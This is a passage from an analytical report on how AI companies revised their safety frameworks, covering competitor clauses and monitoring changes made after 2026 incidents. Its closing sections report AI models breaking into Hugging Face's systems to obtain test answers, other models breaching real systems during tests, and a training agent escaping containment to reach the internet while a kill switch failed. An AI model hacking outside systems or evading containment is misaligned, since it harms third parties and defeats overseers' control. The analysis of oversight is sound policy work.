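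Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 10% for explaining how they make decisions about risk. xAI also scored 10% for its rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model and 0% for regular reporting to senior managers or the board, though it did well on protecting whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the frameworks and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened "without clear justification".

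One of DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In the February 2025 version, a model crossed this threshold if people could use the model, or had used it, to make progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. In announcing the September 2025 version, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version dropped both the example and the years, leaving only "historical rates". It also dropped the words "can or", so the threshold now applied only once the acceleration had happened, which may leave a company too little time to prepare.

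The same revision replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed DeepMind's promise to update the safety case (the company's argument that a model is safe enough) to a statement that it might do so if necessary. DeepMind may still use the same councils and update every safety case, but if it didn't, outsiders could no longer show that it had broken its word.

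DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, so the company doesn't loosen its framework every time. But its account of the changes clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones.

xAI's framework changed most in August 2025 and June 2026. In the first of these revisions, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the second, it removed a numerical standard for releasing a model, which was that the model should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The loss may be small, because a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The passage that replaced it promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety, but gives no figure. As xAI has never explained its revisions, an outsider can't tell whether it had found a better test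 or simply wanted more freedom.

### OpenAI's frameworks of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 30 weakened existing commitments, two strengthened them and ten were additions. OpenAI's changelog, which had 12 numbered items, was clearer than most but properly identified only 18 of the 42 changes.

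The most important change that the changelog omits is a new footnote about models that OpenAI derives from another model. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), give a model extra training (fine-tuning), or store its weights less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run (quantisation). Under the footnote, if the original model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, its derivatives will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

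The rule makes sense for quantisation, because a compressed copy is rarely more capable than the original. But fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something, so a model just below the threshold for biology might cross it after extra training on laboratory methods. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to test such a model, but staff must first notice that the case is unusual.

OpenAI had also promised in 2023 to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but by 2025 this was optional. OpenAI left that change out of the changelog too, although it did disclose there that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

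### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and explained its changes in more detail than any other company, so its record is the best source on the reasons for changes as well as their results. The table covers the main changes outside version 3.0. "Unclear" means the change could make the rule stricter or looser, depending on how Anthropic applies it.

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
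|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun testing |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and act independently prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Looser | The original level was too low to need ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | The interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
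| 2.0 | General standards replace many specific tests and safeguards | Unclear | Specific methods go out of date |
| 2.0 | Staff must write reports on abilities and safeguards, with internal critics and outside experts | Tighter | Decision makers need the full picture |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help for state weapons programmes | Tighter | The policy should show what needs more than ASL-3 |
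| 2.1 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests one safety level ahead | Looser | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers any sophisticated insider | Looser | Theft by staff adds little to these risks |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Unclear | Readers found the old wording ambiguous |
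| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers fewer routes to them | Looser | It should match the main threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The AI research threshold leaves out AI that only offsets a slowdown | Looser | Such progress might not accelerate |
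| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, not all regular staff, see the unredacted risk reports | Looser | Some details are too sensitive |
| 3.4 | A risk report can leave out the last 30 days | Looser | Staff need time to be thorough |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Tighter | It already did so |

Version 2.0 also reworded the central promise of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements in time. Under the new version, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve simpler measures if these gave the same assurance. Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic didn't disclose, since the changelog described the commitment as unchanged. That description has some support, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version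 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and to pause training in some cases. But Anthropic no longer had to pause if other measures would suffice.

Version 2.2 made one change, a footnote that expanded the list of insiders ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. The list had already included the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The footnote extended it to all sophisticated insiders and any insider acting under a state's influence. Anthropic argued that a biological disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

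The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could put the weights online for everyone. Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders. The timing also matters, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The lower standard took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet ASL-3 for the first time.

Version 3.2, by contrast, clearly tightened the rules by giving the Trust powers that the company's managers can't overrule. The Trust has been slow to use them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not asked for an outside review and thinks it should next time.

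The revisions to the AI research threshold are harder to follow but may matter most. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because research also needs computing power, so doubling a team's productivity might not double its pace. Anthropic called the changes in this version "mostly clarificatory", but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the framework.

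Version 3.4 then addressed a case in which AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though the tools doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since the trend might simply continue. A model can still cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. If progress does double, the threshold is also crossed if Anthropic finds it plausible that AI was a major cause.

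Other parts of the policy also depend on this definition. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic redacts important parts of the risk report, Anthropic must get an outside review. Some of its promises about what it will do if it is ahead of its rivals depend on the same threshold. Someone counting revisions would record a change to the definition as one change, even though it affects several duties.

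Version 3.4 was still the latest on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

### Three days late

The change to the testing interval is the easiest to examine because Anthropic published both the problem and its response. The first policy called for a full round of tests at least every three months. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had let staff improve the tests, and that the new version of the policy would extend the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". (Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability.) The changelog added that the three-month limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

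A company could easily detect a dangerous ability sooner by testing less often but more thoroughly. Suppose a quick test every three months has a 50% chance of detecting the ability, and a thorough test every six months has a 90% chance. If the ability appears at a random time, the first quick test comes an average of 1.5 months later. On average, one quick test will miss it, which adds three months, so the company finds out after about 4.5 months. With the thorough tests, the average delay is about 3.7 months. But if the quick test detected the ability more than about 58% of the time, testing every three months would be faster on average. The slower schedule also doubles the longest delay without a missed test, from three months to six.

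Anthropic has published no figures like these, though it gave some evidence that its tests had been too weak. Some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This supports spending more time on each test, but it doesn't show that six months was the right interval. A three-day delay supports only a grace period of a week. Anthropic could also have hired more testers, or kept a quick check every three months alongside a thorough one every six. It did keep one safeguard, which required a new assessment after a large enough increase in the computing power and efficiency behind a model, however recent the last assessment was.

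The same report listed three other shortfalls. Staff had replaced some of the tests the policy specified, left out the basic techniques already mentioned, and, in one area, hadn't designed the tests to show, as the policy required, that a model was a safe distance below the threshold. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more carefully. In the other three cases, including the late tests, it changed or clarified the policy to fit what its staff had done. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed "more flexibility".

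Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results. A company that missed a deadline and didn't disclose it would appear more compliant than one that did.

### Learning or drift?

Safety rules have drifted only if a company has loosened them repeatedly without evidence at each review to justify it. OpenAI's record up to April 2025 contains only one revision, so it can't show drift, however many commitments that revision weakened. DeepMind has loosened its rules and then mostly tightened them. xAI has loosened its rules more than it has tightened them over two large revisions, and nothing it has published would justify the changes. It may have had good reasons that it kept private, but a rule that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little protection against changes made for bad reasons.

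Anthropic's record is long enough to judge, and it is mixed. The company usually gave a reason for loosening a rule but seldom gave evidence that others could examine. It offered some evidence for the longer testing interval, but only an argument for the change on insiders. Anthropic says its promise to define tests one level ahead was unworkable, which is probably true, but dropping it also gave the company more room to delay decisions.

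The second part of the test is whether equally good evidence would have tightened the rules, and Anthropic has some examples in its favour. It added thresholds for AI research and state weapons programmes before any model had caused a disaster. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the report required for a model that had crossed the threshold. These cases count against the premise that rules tighten only after visible harm.

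Of the changes in the changelog, those to the AI research threshold come closest to drift. Both times that readers or staff questioned its meaning in 2026, Anthropic chose the answer that made it harder to cross. Each choice has a sensible explanation, and Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is fine. But if the aim were only to remove ambiguity, some answers should make the threshold easier to cross, and so far none clearly has. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they matter more than earlier ones because models are getting closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that the score on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers rose from 50.3% for Mythos 5 to 62.8% for a newer model that the company uses only internally.

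Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he thinks they should need much better evidence to do so, especially when a release is waiting. The thresholds still have some meaning. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

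The harbour board in the ferry example relaxed its rules because nothing had gone wrong, but AI companies rarely give that reason in these changelogs. Anthropic mostly says that a rule was rigid, unclear, out of date or a poor use of staff time. When Microsoft reduced its reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, it said that it was aligning the timetable with "regulatory obligations". The European code allows at most a year between reviews. A legal minimum meant to raise standards can therefore give a company that already exceeds it a reason to do less.

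None of these explanations mentions sales or competitors, but that is weak evidence that commercial pressure played no part, since the people who find a rule too slow or too rigid are usually trying to finish a model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and in version 3.0 it used competition as part of its argument for changing the rules.

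## The argument that a company cannot hold back alone

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has had one since its first policy in 2023, though it originally covered only an extreme case. Anthropic widened the clause in 2024, and OpenAI wrote its own in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy, partly because of competition, and dropped its general promise to pause.

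Unlike the harbour board, a company worried about competitors can believe that the danger is growing and loosen its rules anyway.

### From emergency exit to general rule

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless the actor was stopped, in a situation where AI would help stop them. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards wouldn't have qualified.

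METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested a broader clause that year, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The clause would let a company continue its work if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

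In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

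OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards in a risk area if a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the rival's safeguards, so if the rival had almost none, OpenAI could satisfy it with very few.

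### What version 3.0 changed

In the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards and temporary measures weren't enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Version 3.0 (2026) contains no such general promise.

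| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough | It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models past the threshold | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Stronger safeguards for later models | Anthropic's own commitments, though mostly undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
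| Thresholds for AI research | One for doing an entry-level researcher's job, another for dramatically faster progress | Only the one for faster progress |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans | Broad standards for future models | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

The recommendations are demanding. For example, if AI could do the work of top research teams, each developer should make a strong argument that even a government-backed team couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If its own models reach that stage, it promises to research better security, keep central records of its AI development, test the models' behaviour and publish findings.

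Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that add significant risk. In each report, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals pose regardless of what it does, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

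Appendix A contains three commitments about rivals. First, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Third, if a rival has a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

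The hardest case, where rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, falls outside all three. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This makes clear that it may pause, but doesn't require it to.

### The argument in four premises

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3.0, has given the fullest defence of the change. Together with Anthropic's own explanation, it amounts to four premises:

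1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones take the lead.
3. Promises that a company won't keep mislead people.
4. If crossing a threshold is very costly, the company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it.

The first premise is true, but companies can use it to excuse too much. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without it, yet together they create all 10 points. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on the old competitor clause would have had a reason to call its own contribution small even when it wasn't.

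The argument is also weakest for a leading company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold, before any rival has created the danger that is supposed to make Anthropic's own contribution small. Anthropic could reply that Appendix A covers the case where it has a clear lead, and that it has promised to report the absolute risk from its models. But a lead of only a few months might not count as clear.

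If no company can hold back alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to get such a law than its own argument calls for. Anthropic answers that it still wants government action, but that politicians have moved slowly and now care more about competitiveness and growth. Its Roadmap included a plan to publish proposals for rules that get stricter as the risk increases. One commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that the European code of practice already requires companies to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. But each company makes that judgement itself, so the code does little to reassure rivals.

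The second premise is a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky expects that if one company paused, some others near the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a pause would persuade few people, because the evidence is in a "grey zone". In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial whose results it had not yet published, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

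Williams and Freund are less pessimistic, since a costly pause would be a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. Mowshowitz argues that accepting the logic of a race makes other companies less willing to bear costs for safety. Another commenter observes that a careful company that speeds up to match a reckless one is no longer careful, so there is less reason to want it in the lead. Karnofsky replies that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can specify those circumstances well enough to promise a pause now. He adds that a leading company is better placed to propose that everyone stop.

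How much a company's pause would reduce safety depends on which rival would take the lead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the results of the July 2026 AI Safety Index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. By this measure, safety would suffer little if the lead passed to OpenAI or Google, and much more if it passed to one of the companies that failed. The argument for staying in the race therefore requires evidence about particular rivals, and Karnofsky declines to name the ones he has in mind.

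### Promises that would not hold

Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long because of a policy like this, so he sees little value in letting people think otherwise. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to agree that honesty about a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. Mowshowitz would also rather a company admit early that it won't keep a promise than break it silently.

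Mowshowitz is angry because people had relied on the promise. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against future temptation. Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing what the conditions were and never said that Anthropic couldn't change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the original text and many staff made the commitments sound far more binding than they turned out to be, and calls this poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but notes that it had always been free to revise the policy.

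Honesty required Anthropic to drop or qualify a promise it didn't expect to keep, but it could have made more modest promises in its place. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Version 3.0 has no such minimums, and the board has to approve a Risk Report only when comparisons with rivals play a major role in the decision to proceed.

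Karnofsky thinks that achievable goals will do more for safety than the old threat of a pause did. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters against weapons requests much harder to get around, which took work from many departments. But he says the requirements for the next level were so daunting that staff could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements. He compares them to runners, who go faster when they aim for a personal record than when they aim for a world record. Mowshowitz doubts that the fear of looking bad will motivate a company as strongly as the prospect of having to stop. Karnofsky's evidence comes from one company, and he led the change himself, but he was well placed to see what staff did.

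### Thresholds nobody wants to cross

Karnofsky's last argument concerns pressure that outsiders rarely see. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want to rely on its decisions staying reasonable.

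Anthropic dealt with this by removing most of the consequences of crossing a threshold, but it could instead have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for some reports on highly capable models. Karnofsky says impartial reviewers are hard to find because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety, and some may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the work. He concedes that the requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help outside reviewers develop by committing to work with them, and that until then it is "grading its own homework".

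Some of the old pressure remains, because outside review and two of the commitments in Appendix A still depend on whether a model is "highly capable". The change also has a drawback. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single event sets off an alarm.

### Four companies retreat

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached certain levels of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

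The finding shows that the retreat was widespread, but not that Anthropic started it, since OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. It also groups weakened commitments with abandoned ones. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. That could have affected the grades, which involve a lot of judgement, but it matters less for the finding on pauses because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Karnofsky could cite the finding as evidence that rivals wouldn't have joined a pause, and his critics could cite it as evidence that each company's retreat makes the next one easier.

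### A game for two companies

A simple game shows when a competitor clause can help. Every quarter, companies A and B each choose between loose safeguards, which they already have, and strict ones, which a more dangerous model would need. Each company gets an invented score that combines its profits with its own fear of a disaster.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
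| A is loose | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A scores one point more with loose safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose loose safeguards and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both companies start strict, and each promises to stay strict unless it sees that the other has loosened. If B loosens and A takes d quarters to notice, B gets 4 points a quarter until then and 1 point a quarter afterwards. Over n quarters, B's total is

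4d + (n − d) = n + 3d

compared with 3n if both stay strict. B does better by staying strict as long as d is less than two-thirds of n. Over three years, B would gain by loosening at the start only if A took more than two years to notice. But if B thinks that the race will be over in six months, it gains if A takes more than four months. A competitor clause is therefore weakest when companies believe that a decisive lead is close. Even in a long race, each company will be tempted to loosen near the end, when it has little left to lose.

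If both companies start with loose safeguards, the same kind of promise can keep them loose. Each says it will become strict once it has strong evidence that the other is strict. Each correctly sees that the other is loose, so neither changes, and each gets 1 point every quarter even if they can observe each other perfectly.

One of them has to go first. If A tries strict safeguards for a quarter, it loses 1 point. If B then follows, A gains 2 points in each later quarter, or 20 points over ten quarters. The trial is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that B will follow. This supports a short experimental pause, but only if A can recover from the delay, because losing its lead for good would be much worse than losing 1 point.

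Karnofsky denies that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B is behind and thinks the danger is exaggerated, so it gets 2 points when both companies are loose and only 1 when both are strict. B will then stay loose whatever A promises, and A loses a point every quarter it is strict. No competitor clause can change this, though a regulator with power over both companies could. Much of the dispute over version 3.0 is about which of these games the companies are playing.

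### When nobody can see what the rival is doing

Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start with strong safeguards for future models and would weaken them only if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In the game, the two policies differ in just one case.

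| Starting point | Rival is clearly strict | Rival is clearly loose | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stay strict | Loosen | Stay strict |
| Loose | Tighten | Stay loose | Stay loose |

Karnofsky writes that it is "very hard" to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He therefore argues against promising a pause whenever evidence about rivals is missing, since Anthropic might have to make a large sacrifice that helped nobody. The same uncertainty means that the conditions in Appendix A will seldom be clearly met. Karnofsky expects the appendix to do little good or harm, and describes it mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

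Starting strict is also vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose both companies are strict, but each has a 10% chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has loosened. The chance that neither makes this mistake for a year is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Once one company loosens by mistake, the other has a real reason to follow. If they check more carefully and cut the error rate to 1%, the chance of a year without false alarms rises to 92%. This supports OpenAI's requirement to confirm what a rival has done, although careful checking takes time, and a company that really has loosened benefits from the delay.

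Both kinds of clause would work better if companies could verify each other's safeguards. Risk Reports could help if every developer published them and outsiders checked them. The joint proposals that companies have put forward since September 2026 could also help. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic found strong protection against misaligned AI, it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately with relevant parties. If its rivals did the same, he thinks commitments like those in Appendix A could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom.

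One revision can't be drift by itself, and Anthropic had some evidence from its own experience that its old policy was distorting its work. But when it removed its general promise to pause in version 3.0, it relied on a forecast about rivals, and it now has to delay a model only with "clear" or "strong" evidence about those rivals.

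## What AI companies changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks, and by December it had paused training twice and proposed limits for the whole industry. Some of the changes followed a test result instead of the breach, and OpenAI had committed to those in advance. The response is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the last premise of the drift argument, that companies tighten their rules only after visible harm.

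### The breach and the Astra finding

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the Hugging Face breach happened during a test of how well its models could attack computer systems. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it wasn't monitoring the prototype. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

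Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

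On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

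The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in 2025 requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security standards and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

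OpenAI described its wider changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn from scores on tasks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for research that runs code written by models.

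Monitoring was probably the most expensive permanent change. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

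### Which changes waited for harm

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the breach had made them more urgent.

| When | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The breach |
| 7 August | It paused Astra work with inadequate security and monitored all use of Astra as an agent | The Astra tests |
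| By 18 August | It monitored all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | The breach |
| By 18 August | It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | Both |

The changes of 7 August count against the premise that the incidents prompted companies to change. Astra had harmed nobody, and OpenAI slowed its development because of what the model could do in tests. Similarly, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached a lower threshold for biology. Still, the breach may have influenced the Astra decision. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This was a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made it about a month after another test had gone badly wrong, while members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been as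 cautious without the breach and the bill.

OpenAI was following an existing rule with Astra, but it added the requirement to monitor all tests of Sol-level models only after the breach. Until then, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which didn't include the test from which the models escaped. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the premise. A capability threshold can trigger stronger safeguards against a danger that a company has foreseen, but OpenAI recognized what it had missed only after an incident.

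OpenAI also followed its old rule fairly loosely. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold, but some Astra training continued where security met the new standards. OpenAI could reply that the framework also refers to reducing the risk sufficiently during development, and that in August it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. Crossing the threshold slowed Astra down but didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it by late October.

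The Financial Times also reported a change in the opposite direction, saying that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that its leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, separate people are in charge of biology and cyber risks. This arrangement could make it harder for the company to assess the overall danger, or it could be an ordinary reorganisation.

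### The statements of 12 September

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the leaders of four rival AI companies came out in favour of slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. That morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for pacing AI development and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public in 2026, a decision with a real commercial cost.

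The companies also had something to gain. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

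Amodei's proposal also has a limit that resembles a competitor clause, but for countries. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, because slowing down further would let those rivals pull ahead. If the lead were three months, companies could slow down by at most three months, even if the safety work took longer.

One part of the plan was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,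 on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they are missing but still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, although its August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

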